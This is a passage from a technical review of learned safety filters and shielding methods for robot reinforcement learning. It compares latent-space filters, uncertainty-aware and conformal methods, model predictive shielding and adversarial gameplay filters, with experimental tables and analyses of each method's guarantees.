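The second test was a block-lifting task similar to the one in Recovery RL. A simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as they did not fall over. In one 28-step sequence, the critic's value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier detected a failure only in the last image, when the blocks were down.

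| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk critic, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Each row covers 50 episodes, so the difference between 20% and 28% could be due to chance. Halving the risk limit had a much clearer effect, stopping the robot from finishing most episodes while preventing few additional failures.

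Finally, a real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from recordings of 1,000 random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills. One task policy had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it lifted the open bag by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were of a single sweet. A well-trained policy lost one sweet in 15 runs without the filter and one in 15 runs with it, which suggests that the filter was not too cautious.

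The same filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with bags of plain and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. With the plain M&M's, it started to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

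### Why a classifier makes the value jump

A classifier only needs to output the correct sign, so training pushes its output towards one number for safe images, say 1, and another for failures, say −1. For the car approaching a wall at 10 m/s, the safety value is then 1 at 30 m and still 1 at 10.5 m, the last point in the earlier table from which the car can stop. If the car coasts for one more step, the value drops to −0.70 with γ = 0.99. With distance as the margin, the undiscounted value would fall steadily from 20 to 0.5 and then to −0.5.

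A filter that switches to a recovery policy can work with such a jump if the critic puts it in exactly the right place. A filter that makes the smallest correction needs more information, because it has to compare how much safety each action gives up. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, use the rule

Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α ( V(z) − ε )

and execute the allowed action closest to the proposal. Here ε is a small safety threshold. With α = 0.85, an action may use up at most 15% of the remaining margin. If the value is flat, every action passes until the last moment, when only the most drastic ones do.

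They first change how the classifier is trained, adding a loss term that pushes the slope of ℓ towards a fixed value along straight lines between safe and failed latent states. The labels are still yes or no, but the output now changes gradually between the two groups.

They also prove a limit on the slope of the safety value:

slope of V ≤ slope of ℓ × max( 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL) )

L limits how much two nearby states can move apart in one step, and the proof requires γL to be below 1. With γ = 0.99, the distance between them can grow by at most about 1% per step. Because the formula gives an upper limit, it shows that a smooth margin is sufficient for a smooth value. It doesn't prove the paper's stronger conclusion that a smooth margin is necessary, although the car example illustrates how a steep margin can cause a jump in the value.

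The second change is to the critic's training data. The recovery policy's rollouts contain few of the actions that a task policy proposes, which are the actions the filter has to evaluate. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues therefore take half of the rollouts from a task policy.

On a simulated car, the smooth classifier reduced the largest one-step jump in ℓ by 86%. The paper reports that smallest-correction filtering made the average correction 45% smaller than a switching filter with the same smooth critic. But that switching filter made larger corrections than the original one, and the reduction relative to the original was about 27%.

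The benefit was easier to see on the Skittles robot, where each filter had 60 trials:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching, smooth classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smallest correction, ordinary classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smallest correction, smooth classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, so the smooth classifier's advantage was in helping the robot finish the task. The mixed training data improved safety. In a separate test with a fixed, unsafe lifting motion, a critic trained without task-policy rollouts allowed spills in 20% of trials.

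The filter searches by sampling actions, and it can check 7,600 in about 10 milliseconds because the critic evaluates each one directly. Running the world model on each candidate took 115 milliseconds for 30 actions, and 50 actions exceeded the graphics card's memory.

### Changing the constraint at run time

A trained classifier fixes the definition of failure. If a table-sweeping robot has learned to avoid the left corner and must now avoid the right one, it needs a new classifier, critic and recovery policy. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user supply an image of the outcome to avoid. The margin depends on how similar the current latent state is to that image, and the critic and recovery policy take the image as an extra input. During training, any recorded image can be the one to avoid.

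Similarity in a world model's latent space may have little to do with safety. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small network to rearrange the latent states so that similarity reflects the positions of the objects. On a simulated car, the critic misclassified 48% of unsafe states as safe without this network and 8% with it.

Conformal calibration, a statistical method, sets the similarity limit from held-out examples. If a user supplies 99 pairs of images that should count as the same failure and wants to recognise at least 90% of such pairs, the method ranks the pairs from most to least similar and uses the similarity of the 90th as the limit. A new pair from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of being recognised. This guarantee covers recognising a failure in an image, but predicting one still depends on the critic and the world model.

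On a real robot arm sweeping chocolates, AnySafe responded to a forbidden region between two regions covered by fixed filters, none of which detected it. The method has so far worked only for constraints that resemble images in the world model's training data, and it needs labels for the objects' positions.

Language would be a more convenient way to set a constraint. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train one critic that takes camera images and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box". They train it in simulator rollouts instead of a world model, so its errors do not come from a world model. When a robot arm had to place a block, the filter reduced collisions with forbidden objects from 76% to 46% of episodes, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%.

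The filter responded to the sentence. In the placing task, when the controller steered the arm towards an object, the arm hit the forbidden object in 26% of runs and touched an unmentioned one in 74%. With objects that were new to the filter, it hit the forbidden one in 52% of runs. Better vision alone would not prevent these collisions, because a filter given the exact object positions also had a collision rate of 46% in the main placing test.

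Tabbara and colleagues also asked eleven vision-language models whether an image showed a violation of a stated constraint. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of the failures. They therefore used measured distances to define failure in their experiments.

### How a harmless prediction approves a harmful action

The M&M's spilled because a bag looked familiar but moved differently. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give a simpler example of how such an error spreads. Their world model learned from images of a car that never entered a forbidden rectangle. When they used it to simulate actions that drove the car into the rectangle, the predicted car jumped out to a safe position, because the model had only learned to predict scenes like those in its data.

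The classifier then correctly classifies the predicted scene as safe. The critic's update passes this result back to the previous state, so driving into the rectangle gets a positive safety value. When the car later approaches the real rectangle, the filter runs the same model, gets the same harmless prediction and approves the action, even though only the transition model has made a mistake.

The margin equation makes this kind of error especially harmful because a state's value depends on its best action. If the world model wrongly predicts that even one action is harmless, that is enough to make a state look safe when failure is unavoidable, and the recovery policy may choose that action.

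### Treating disagreement as danger

Seo and colleagues' remedy, UNISafe, trains several extra networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. The disagreement u becomes part of the margin:

margin = min( ℓ(z), κ (limit − u) )

The constant κ puts the two terms on a similar scale. If u exceeds the limit, the margin is negative even when the predicted scene looks harmless, so the filter learns to avoid unpredictable transitions, as Dyna-SAuR's filter does.

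The networks predict distributions because some outcomes are random. UNISafe measures how much wider the combined prediction is than the individual ones, which separates a lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes for a bouncing ball, u is low.

Seo and colleagues set the limit on disagreement by conformal calibration. For each held-out trajectory, they find a level of disagreement that only a small share of its steps exceed. They then choose a limit that is at least as high as this level in most of the trajectories. This guarantees that new trajectories from the same source will rarely trigger false alarms. It doesn't guarantee any minimum probability of detecting an unfamiliar transition, because there are no examples of those to calibrate on.

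In a simulated car test with no failures in the training data, UNISafe correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the limit by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to only 43%.

They also tested an arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack, with 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did not finish | Steps with intervention |
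|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe without separating randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it intervened on more than a third of all steps. The version in the last row failed slightly less often, although the paper describes the main version as having the lowest failure rate. Separating randomness mainly helped the robot finish its task.

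Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm to replay 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. UNISafe prevented more of these collapses than the ordinary latent filter did.

### When the networks agree on the wrong future

Disagreement is a useful warning only if it rises when the predictions are wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether it does in the kind of world model used in Dreamer. They trained the model on four simulated movement tasks, ran imagined rollouts of 50 steps and then executed the same actions in the simulator. An extra network estimated the robot's body position from each latent state, and they compared the predicted positions with the actual ones in the simulator.

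In rollouts from familiar states, the position error kept growing while the networks' disagreement stayed low. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the same low level, even though the error remained. By contrast, when an ensemble that predicted physical quantities directly started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement was high.

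Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the latent rollout drifts towards situations that are common in the training data. Every further step then resembles the data, so the networks agree on what would happen next in the predicted situation, even though the real robot is in a different one. They measured the gap between disagreement and error, but their evidence for the drift comes mostly from two-dimensional plots, which they treat as observations rather than proof.

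The imagined rollouts also overestimated the reward. The experiments did not include safety filters, so they do not show how often UNISafe would miss a failure for this reason. UNISafe has some protection because the margin equation keeps the lowest margin along a rollout. If the networks disagree clearly at the step where the rollout goes wrong, later agreement cannot cancel the alarm. The rollouts from familiar states are more worrying for a filter, because small errors accumulated without high disagreement at any step.

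### Checking the critic's last prediction

Another remedy is to adjust the filter's threshold while the system runs, as ACoFi does (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026, *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*). After each action, ACoFi uses the new image to calculate the target from the margin equation and compares it with the value the critic gave the action beforehand. If the critic's value was 0.5 and the target is 0.3, the critic overestimated the action's value by 0.2. Large overestimates raise the threshold that the next proposal has to pass.

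The method uses adaptive conformal inference, which doesn't require new data to resemble the calibration data. It keeps an allowance q based on past errors and checks whether each new error exceeds it. The setting that determines q then changes by

α_next = α_now + λ ( α − miss )

where miss is 1 if the error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. A lower setting gives a larger allowance and a more cautious filter. With a target α of 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the setting by 0.04 and any other step raises it by 0.01, so the two balance at one miss in every five steps. After 600 steps, the share of misses is guaranteed to be within 3 percentage points of 20%, if the setting starts at 0.2.

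This guarantee concerns whether the critic's current estimate is consistent with its later ones. If an inaccurate world model has made the critic overestimate the safety of both the current state and the next one, the two values can match perfectly while the robot moves towards a failure.

Huriot and colleagues' results have the same limitation because they use the critic to count unsafe steps, so the count misses any doomed state that the critic wrongly rates as safe. In a simulated driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the car spent 140 steps in states rated as unsafe when it used a fixed threshold. With the most cautious version of ACoFi, it spent 20, but it reached 0.8 goals per run instead of 1.2. Huriot and colleagues trained the critic with exact distances from the simulator, which a robot with only a camera would not have.

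### Measuring the world model's error

A third approach compares the world model's predictions with what the camera sees. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, calculate at every step

error = ‖ latent state from the new image − predicted latent state ‖

Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent errors into a radius. For each proposed action, the filter predicts the next latent state and uses a few gradient steps to search for the lowest safety value within that radius of the prediction. It approves the action only if the lowest value it finds is above the threshold.

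Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.30, the threshold is 0.15, and the value falls by at most 0.1 per unit of latent distance. If the radius is 0.5, the value could be as low as 0.25, so the robot may continue. If recent errors have raised the radius to 2, the value could be as low as 0.10, so the recovery policy takes over. Calibration trajectories set a maximum radius to keep the search reasonably close to the prediction. The radius starts at this maximum because the filter has no recent errors to use yet.

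Cao and Bansal compared the three remedies on a simulated car with a world model trained on 1,500 ordinary drives. They then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast.

| Method | What it measures | What happened in the slippery zone |
|---|---|---|
| UNISafe | Disagreement between networks | Stayed below its limit, and the car crashed |
| ACoFi | Mismatch between the critic's successive values | Stayed at zero for several steps, and the car crashed |
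| Cao and Bansal's filter | Mismatch between prediction and observation | Rose sharply, and the car steered away |

The networks in UNISafe based their predictions on familiar states and actions, so nothing caused those predictions to differ. A map of their disagreement looked the same inside and outside the zone. The table describes one illustrated drive, so it shows how the methods can fail but not how often.

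### A vase and a tomato

In Cao and Bansal's second test, a simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the world model's ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. Cao and Bansal then introduced larger errors by changing the length of the model's time step or delaying the camera images by two or four steps. With these errors, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the ordinary latent filter and ACoFi.

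UNISafe had even fewer failures, but it left many more episodes unfinished. It often treated the arm's situation as unfamiliar, and the recovery policy intervened so many times that the arm stalled. The new filter also left more episodes unfinished than it had without the added errors. It moved the arm back to safety, but the task policy had never learned to continue from there. Leaving an episode unfinished is usually better than breaking a vase, but a robot that often stops halfway may need a person to restart it.

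In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal recorded 20 successful and 20 failed throws under each of three conditions, then replayed each throw with each of four filters, for 480 runs.

- **Ordinary throws.** All four filters rescued many of the throws that would otherwise have failed.
- **Sudden, forceful throws.** The new filter and UNISafe still rescued many, while the ordinary latent filter and ACoFi prevented few failures.
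- **Images delayed by ten steps.** The new filter rescued about twice as many throws as the next best method.

When images are delayed, the filter responds to a mismatch without needing to identify whether the model or the camera caused it. UNISafe responded too little in this condition, probably because the old images still looked familiar. The replays followed fixed action sequences, so they could not show the stalling that UNISafe caused in the simulated arm test. They also give only rough estimates of the rescue rates, because there were 20 throws of each kind per condition.

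Searching for the lowest value slows the new filter, which needed 39.6 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the others. This still fits within the 67 milliseconds available to a robot that acts 15 times per second, but one that acts more often might need a smaller model or a shorter search.

Once it has some data, the method also becomes more cautious only after it observes an error, which is too late if the first bad prediction leads to a doomed state. The critic still comes from the wrong world model, so its values in the slippery zone are calculated as if the car will travel at the normal speed from the next step onwards. The larger radius adds a buffer against that mistake, but the method doesn't calculate how much earlier the car has to turn.

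Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the real error exceeds the radius. With the hardware settings, in at least 75% of new trajectories this happens on no more than

45% + 17/T

of the T steps. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the limit is 56%. The theorem therefore allows the error to exceed the radius more than half the time, and it says nothing about the probability of a spill or a collision. It also assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration ones, which may stop being true once the filter intervenes, because the calibration set may contain no recoveries.

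## What guarantees are available, and under which assumptions?

Conformal calibration limits how often a prediction is wrong. Neither it nor a threshold on a learned safety critic limits how often a robot fails. If an engineer knew that the critic never overestimated the safety margin by more than 0.6 m, they could approve only states with a predicted margin of at least 0.6 m, and all of those states would be safe. But testing cannot establish such a limit for untested states.

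If a critic classifies 10,000 test states without a mistake, we can be 95% confident that it misclassifies fewer than about 0.03% of states drawn from the same distribution. A robot that takes 50 steps per second passes through 10,000 states in 200 seconds, so an error rate of 0.03% would still mean about three mistakes in that time. The error rate in deployment may be higher, because training a policy for reward tends to steer it toward states that the critic wrongly classifies as safe.

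A guarantee has to rest on something besides the critic's output, such as a simulated escape that ends in a state known to be safe, or a backup policy whose risk is known.

### Checking an escape before every action

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, uses simulated escapes. Model predictive shielding (MPS) starts from a set of invariant states, in which a known controller can keep the system safe forever. For a car, these are the states in which it is parked. Before each action, the shield does the following:

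1. Simulate the task policy's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate a backup policy for up to N steps.
3. Execute the proposed action if the backup policy reaches an invariant state without a failure on the way. Otherwise, execute the backup policy's action.

Bastani proves by induction that a system that starts in an invariant state never fails under this rule, if the model is exact and the dynamics are deterministic. If the shield approves an action, it has just found an escape from the next state. If it rejects the action, it takes the first step of the escape it already had, and the rest of that escape is still available.

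When the car is moving at 10 m/s and is 12 m from the wall, the shield lets it coast, because coasting brings it to 11 m, where full braking still stops it 1 m short of the wall. At the same speed but 10.5 m from the wall, the shield makes the car brake, because coasting would bring it to 9.5 m, where even full braking would end in a crash.

The shield approves an action only if the rollout after it reaches safety, so a short rollout makes the shield cautious rather than unsafe. If the rollout covers only ten steps of braking, the car can never exceed 5 m/s, because at a higher speed it could not stop within those steps. A planner that only checks for failures within ten steps would approve an action that leads to a crash on the eleventh.

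The proof makes no assumptions about the backup policy outside the invariant states. The policy can be a neural network that often fails, because the shield relies only on escapes that succeed in simulation. A poor backup policy leads to more rejected actions and less reward.

Some systems, unlike a parked car, need active control to stay safe. A pole balanced on a cart falls at the slightest disturbance, so Bastani adds a linear feedback controller that keeps it upright. To find where this controller is safe, he looks for a function of the state that never increases while the controller runs. If the function starts below some limit, it stays below that limit. When the dynamics are polynomial, a computer can prove that the function never increases for a whole region of states at once.

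In Bastani's test, a cart had to move to the right while keeping its pole within 0.15 radians of upright. The learned policy was safe even without a shield over 200 steps, the length it was trained on. Over 1,000 steps, the share of safe states fell to almost zero without the shield but stayed at 100% with it. The proof does not strictly cover this test, because the cart's dynamics are not polynomial and Bastani verified an approximation of them.

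*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random dynamics. The extended method samples many rollouts and guarantees recovery only with a certain probability.

### Planning a recovery that also makes progress

Under MPS, a robot can get stuck in front of an obstacle because the task policy and the backup policy work against each other, as they can in TU-Recovery. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the backup action with a plan. When the shield rejects a proposal, their method, DMPS, searches for the n-step plan that maximises

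r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

Every state in the plan must be recoverable, meaning the original backup policy could still bring the robot to safety from there. If the search finds no such plan, the robot executes the backup action.

Q is the task policy's ordinary reward critic. Its errors can lead the robot along a poor route but cannot make it unsafe, because the recoverability check does not use Q. In planners that rely on a terminal safety value, by contrast, an error in that value can cause a crash.

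Banerjee and colleagues measure what a recovery costs by its regret. In a state where the shield takes over, this is the best achievable return minus the return from taking the shield's action and acting optimally afterwards. They prove that, as the search gets more thorough, the regret in each such state falls to at most

2Bγⁿ

where B is the largest error of Q in the states that the plan can reach. The bound shrinks exponentially with the length of the plan, but slowly if γ is high. With γ = 0.99 and the five-step plans used in the experiments, it is still 1.9B. Most of the benefit at that length has to come from a good Q.

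The proof also assumes that the planner is allowed to choose the best route. Suppose the fastest safe route passes so close to a wall that a skilled driver could avoid a crash only by swerving, but the backup policy can only brake. The planner must reject that route however long its plans are, so some regret remains.

Banerjee and colleagues compared DMPS with MPS on 13 simulated tasks. On the five tasks without moving obstacles, neither method's trained policy triggered the shield, but DMPS earned much higher returns on two of them. The other eight tasks had moving obstacles, and in some the robot had to reach a goal through openings in rotating walls. The table gives averages over five runs on four of these eight tasks, for a robot that can accelerate in any direction and one that steers with two driven wheels.

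| Task | Interventions per episode: MPS | Interventions per episode: DMPS | Return: MPS | Return: DMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, free-moving robot | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles, wheeled robot | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Two thick rotating walls, free-moving robot | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick rotating walls, wheeled robot | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

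Over all eight tasks with moving obstacles, DMPS intervened 76% less often. Its task policy learns from the planner's actions and receives a penalty whenever it triggers the shield, so it needed fewer interventions on the rotating-wall tasks as training went on. Three methods that treat safety as a penalty or an average limit earned negative returns on all eight tasks because they learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

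DMPS requires a perfect deterministic model for safety, and these experiments provided one, so they do not test that assumption. Planning took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code. One-step plans did not work. The agent learned faster with nine-step plans than with five-step plans, but its final performance was about the same.

### Simulating the worst disturbance

Real robots slip, and people bump into them. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this by adding an adversary to the simulated escape. The engineer specifies a range of disturbances the robot must withstand, such as any push of up to 50 newtons. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to an elevator, which must be safe for every load up to its limit, not just 95% of them.

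The adversary and the recovery policy train against each other in a simulator. They share a critic with the value

V(s) = max over actions, min over disturbances, of min( g(s), max( ℓ(s), V(s′) ) )

As in the safety margin equation, g is the distance to failure. The new term ℓ is nonnegative when the robot is standing in a stable pose and negative otherwise. The value is therefore nonnegative only if the robot can reach a stable pose without falling, whatever the adversary does.

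At run time, the filter uses the two trained policies instead of the critic. It simulates the task policy's next action and then the recovery policy, with the adversary pushing the robot throughout. If the robot reaches a stable pose, the filter allows the action. One rollout is enough in principle, because a recovery that succeeds under the worst disturbance also succeeds under every milder one.

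*Gameplay Filters* reports tests on a four-legged Spirit S40 robot, whose simulated model has 36 state variables. People tugged the robot with a rope as it walked, and it also crossed irregular ground, which its training did not include.

| Controller | Tugging: runs without a fall | Tugs withstood | Irregular ground: runs without a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 |
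| Filter with a threshold on the critic | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
| No filter | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 |

With the gameplay filter, every fall happened under a force above the 50-newton limit. The comparison is rough because tugs cannot be repeated exactly. But the threshold and the rollout used the same trained critic and policies, so simulating the escape seems to have corrected some of the critic's mistakes.

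A simulated test also supports the requirement to end in a stable pose. With that requirement, every run stayed safe, even with rollouts of only ten steps. A filter that only checked for falls within the rollout did worse at short horizons than no filter.

The argument fails if the learned adversary is not the worst one. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary to defeat each controller and played 1,000 simulated games from the same starting states. The gameplay filter kept the robot safe in 84% to 89% of games with random disturbances, but in only 3% against the adversary trained to defeat it. Against that same adversary, the critic filter kept the robot safe in 10% of games, and the recovery policy alone did so in 17%. Some starting states may have been impossible for any controller, but in at least 14% of games the gameplay filter lost where the recovery policy alone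 would have won. In those games, the filter must have approved actions after its own, weaker adversary failed to find the dangerous push.

Nguyen and colleagues say that the filter should not be the only safeguard for a system where failure would be catastrophic, because they have no strong guarantee that its training converges. *ISAACS* (2022), which introduced this kind of training, instead allows an action only if the recovery that follows is certified safe. These certificates cover every possible disturbance, but they also cause many unnecessary interventions. *MAGICS* (2024) presents an adversarial training method that provably converges, though convergence alone does not show that the final adversary is the worst possible one.

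### Counting failures in simulated futures

If outcomes are random and no invariant set of states is known, a shield can still estimate the probability of failure. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) does this with a learned world model. The shield simulates the task policy m times from the current state and calculates the fraction of rollouts that stay safe for n steps. It approves the proposed action only if this fraction is at least 1 − Δ + ε, where 1 − Δ is the required probability of safety and ε is how far off the estimate may be. Otherwise, a learned backup policy takes over.

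The estimate is within ε of the true probability, with confidence 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

and the model's error per step, defined as in the bound for LOOP, is at most ε/n.

In their experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli used Δ = 0.1, ε = 0.09, m = 512 and a horizon of 30 steps. The shield therefore approved an action only if at least 507 of the 512 rollouts were safe. With these numbers, the bound gives δ = 0.25, so the confidence in each estimate is only 75%. Reaching 95% would take 911 rollouts. With a perfect model, 512 rollouts would give more than 99.9%, because all of ε could be used for sampling error.

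The condition on the model is much harder to meet, because its error per step may not exceed 0.09/30 = 0.003. Even this limit is too loose. If the real system fails with probability 0.003 at every step and the model never predicts a failure, their n-step probabilities differ by 0.086 after n = 30 steps. The proof relies on a bound of half of n times the error per step, which is only 0.045 here. Limiting the error per step to 0.0015 fixes the proof.

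Goodall and Belardinelli also calculate how much data a table-based model needs to reach a given accuracy. A robot on a grid with four actions and four possible next positions would have to try every action in each position about 11.5 million times to reach an error of 0.003 with 95% confidence. No comparable calculation exists for a neural network that learns from images.

The world model's rollouts are only 15 steps long. Two safety critics cover the remaining 15 steps, and the shield counts a rollout as safe if

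predicted cost + critic's estimate < γ²⁹C

where C is the cost of a failure. This condition correctly rejects a failure that is certain to happen within 30 steps. It can miss one that is merely likely. With γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.75C. If a rollout ends in a state with a 50% chance of failure soon afterwards, an exact critic adds at most 0.5C, and the rollout counts as safe. If all 512 rollouts end in such states, the shield reports a failure probability of zero when the true one is 50%. The sampling bound therefore applies to full-length rollouts and not to those that a critic extends. The shield also uses the smaller of the two critics' estimates, to avoid unnecessary interventions, whereas Recovery RL uses the larger.

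Even a correct estimate shows only that the task policy would probably stay safe for the next 30 steps. It does not guarantee that the backup policy can prevent a failure after the shield rejects an action.

The method was tested on five Atari games with safety rules such as not crashing the car or running out of oxygen. The table compares its violations during ten million training steps with those of DreamerV3 (the same learner without a shield) and a Lagrangian version of DreamerV3.

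| Game | No shield | Lagrangian | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, and the best score was about the same or higher. Avoiding damage often helps a player to score, so safety and reward conflicted less here than they would in driving under time pressure. Each result comes from a single run. Thousands of violations remained, which is unsurprising because the model, the critics and the backup policy all start untrained. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extends the approach to tasks with continuous actions.

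### Comparing each action with a known backup

An engineer may have no accurate model but already own a controller that rarely fails. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, build a guarantee on such a controller. Their critic Q estimates the risk of an action if the backup policy takes over afterwards, and the filter intervenes when

Q(s, proposed action) − Q(s, backup action) > η

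The left side is the action's advantage, which here means its extra risk. If Q is exact and η is zero, every approved action is at least as safe as the backup action, so the filtered system is at least as safe as the backup policy from the same starting states. The backup policy does not have to be safe everywhere. In a state where immediate failure is certain whatever the robot does, all actions have the same risk, so the filter lets the robot explore, whereas a fixed limit on Q would reject every action.

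For an inexact critic, they prove that

P(failure) ≤ Q(start, backup) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ)

P(failure) is a discounted probability. σ is the largest amount by which the critic's estimate for an action falls below the risk implied by its estimates for the next states. A critic that overestimates risk can have σ = 0. If every estimate is within e of the backup policy's true risk, σ is at most (1 + γ)e.

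The bound divides by 1 − γ because small losses accumulate. Each approved action can add σ + η to the risk, and with γ = 0.99, about 100 steps matter. A critic whose error never exceeds 0.01 can therefore add as much as 1.99 to the bound, which makes it useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. To add no more than 0.05, the error would have to stay below 0.00025 in every state. The bound for Conservative Safety Critics is even more sensitive because it divides by (1 − γ)².

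Wagener and colleagues show that planning k exact steps ahead in a model shrinks σ to γᵏ times its original value, but halving it takes 69 steps when γ = 0.99.

The SAILR algorithm also trains the policy to do without the filter. In the policy's training data, each intervention ends the episode with a reward of −1, so an ordinary reinforcement learner can train on the data without a separate safety constraint. If the trained policy's return in this modified task is within ε of the best possible, removing the filter raises the bound on the failure probability by at most ε. This guarantee addresses the concern that a policy may come to depend on its filter, although ε is hard to measure for a neural network.

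SAILR's policy loses reward wherever the best policy would trigger the filter. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. If the best policy has a 1% discounted chance of triggering an intervention, SAILR's policy may earn up to 2 + ε less. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had far fewer unsafe training episodes than standard safe-learning methods, and its final policies were safe without intervention.

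### When a large penalty marks the safe set

All the methods so far represent safety and reward separately. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that an ordinary value function can represent both if the penalty for failure is large enough. Every optimal controller is then safe and collects as much reward as the best controller that never fails. Raising the penalty further does not change this.

The condition behind the result is that every state from which failure is unavoidable must be less attractive than every state from which the system can stay safe. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the dynamics are deterministic, and a failure costs p once and ends the episode. If every doomed state leads to a failure within H* steps, its value is at most

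(1 − γ^H*)/(1 − γ) − γ^H* p

A state from which the system can stay safe has a value of at least 0. For the car, with H* = 20 and γ = 0.95, any p above 35.8 gives every doomed state a negative value, so a threshold of zero on the ordinary value function separates the two kinds of state. SMBPO relies on the same argument, but its penalty continues after failure.

The result holds for exact values. With p = 40, a doomed state's value can be as high as −1.5 and a parked car's as low as 0, so a small error can reverse their order. With p = 400, the doomed state's value is at most −131. The gap is much wider, but the network has to learn a steep drop exactly where the car loses its last chance to brake, and it has few training examples there. *Safe Value Functions* also notes that the true boundary, which is needed to check the condition directly, is rarely known accurately.

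### What each guarantee needs

| Method | Model | Known safe behaviour | What an inaccurate critic does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | Exact and deterministic | A controller for the invariant states | No critic is involved |
| DMPS | Exact and deterministic | As for MPS | Reduces reward |
| Gameplay filter | Accurate up to bounded disturbances | A stable pose | Weakens the trained adversary and recovery policy |
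| Approximate model-based shielding | Very small error at every step | None for the estimate, but a working backup to act on it | Hides failures after the rollout ends |
| Advantage-based intervention | None | A backup that is safe from the start | Adds up to (1 + γ)e/(1 − γ) to the bound |
| Large penalty | None | None, but safe behaviour must be possible | Can rank a doomed state above a safe one |

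The choice of method depends on what an engineer can check. Car makers measure braking distances, and a parked car is safe in most places, so MPS suits a car on a dry test track. On ice, the braking model is wrong and the proof does not apply. A walking robot has no equally dependable escape. SafeExplorer's recovery policy for the simulated Ant is unreliable, so it would be a poor reference for advantage-based intervention. MPS could still use that policy, because MPS would reject the escapes that fail in simulation, but only if the simulation included whatever caused the falls.

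Several papers from 2025 and 2026 relax one of these requirements. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* replaces the exact model with a learned one that estimates its uncertainty. Its guarantee therefore depends on those estimates being large enough, and the engineer still has to supply the safe set. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025) identifies the need for a supplied safe set as the common limitation of MPS, its robust version and DMPS, and proposes getting the safety feedback from a model predictive controller.

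*RECREG* (2026) extends recovery-based shielding to regular safety properties. These are rules that a simple state machine can check from the sequence of events so far, such as "never open the valve before the pump has stopped", so they cover failures that can't be detected from any single state.

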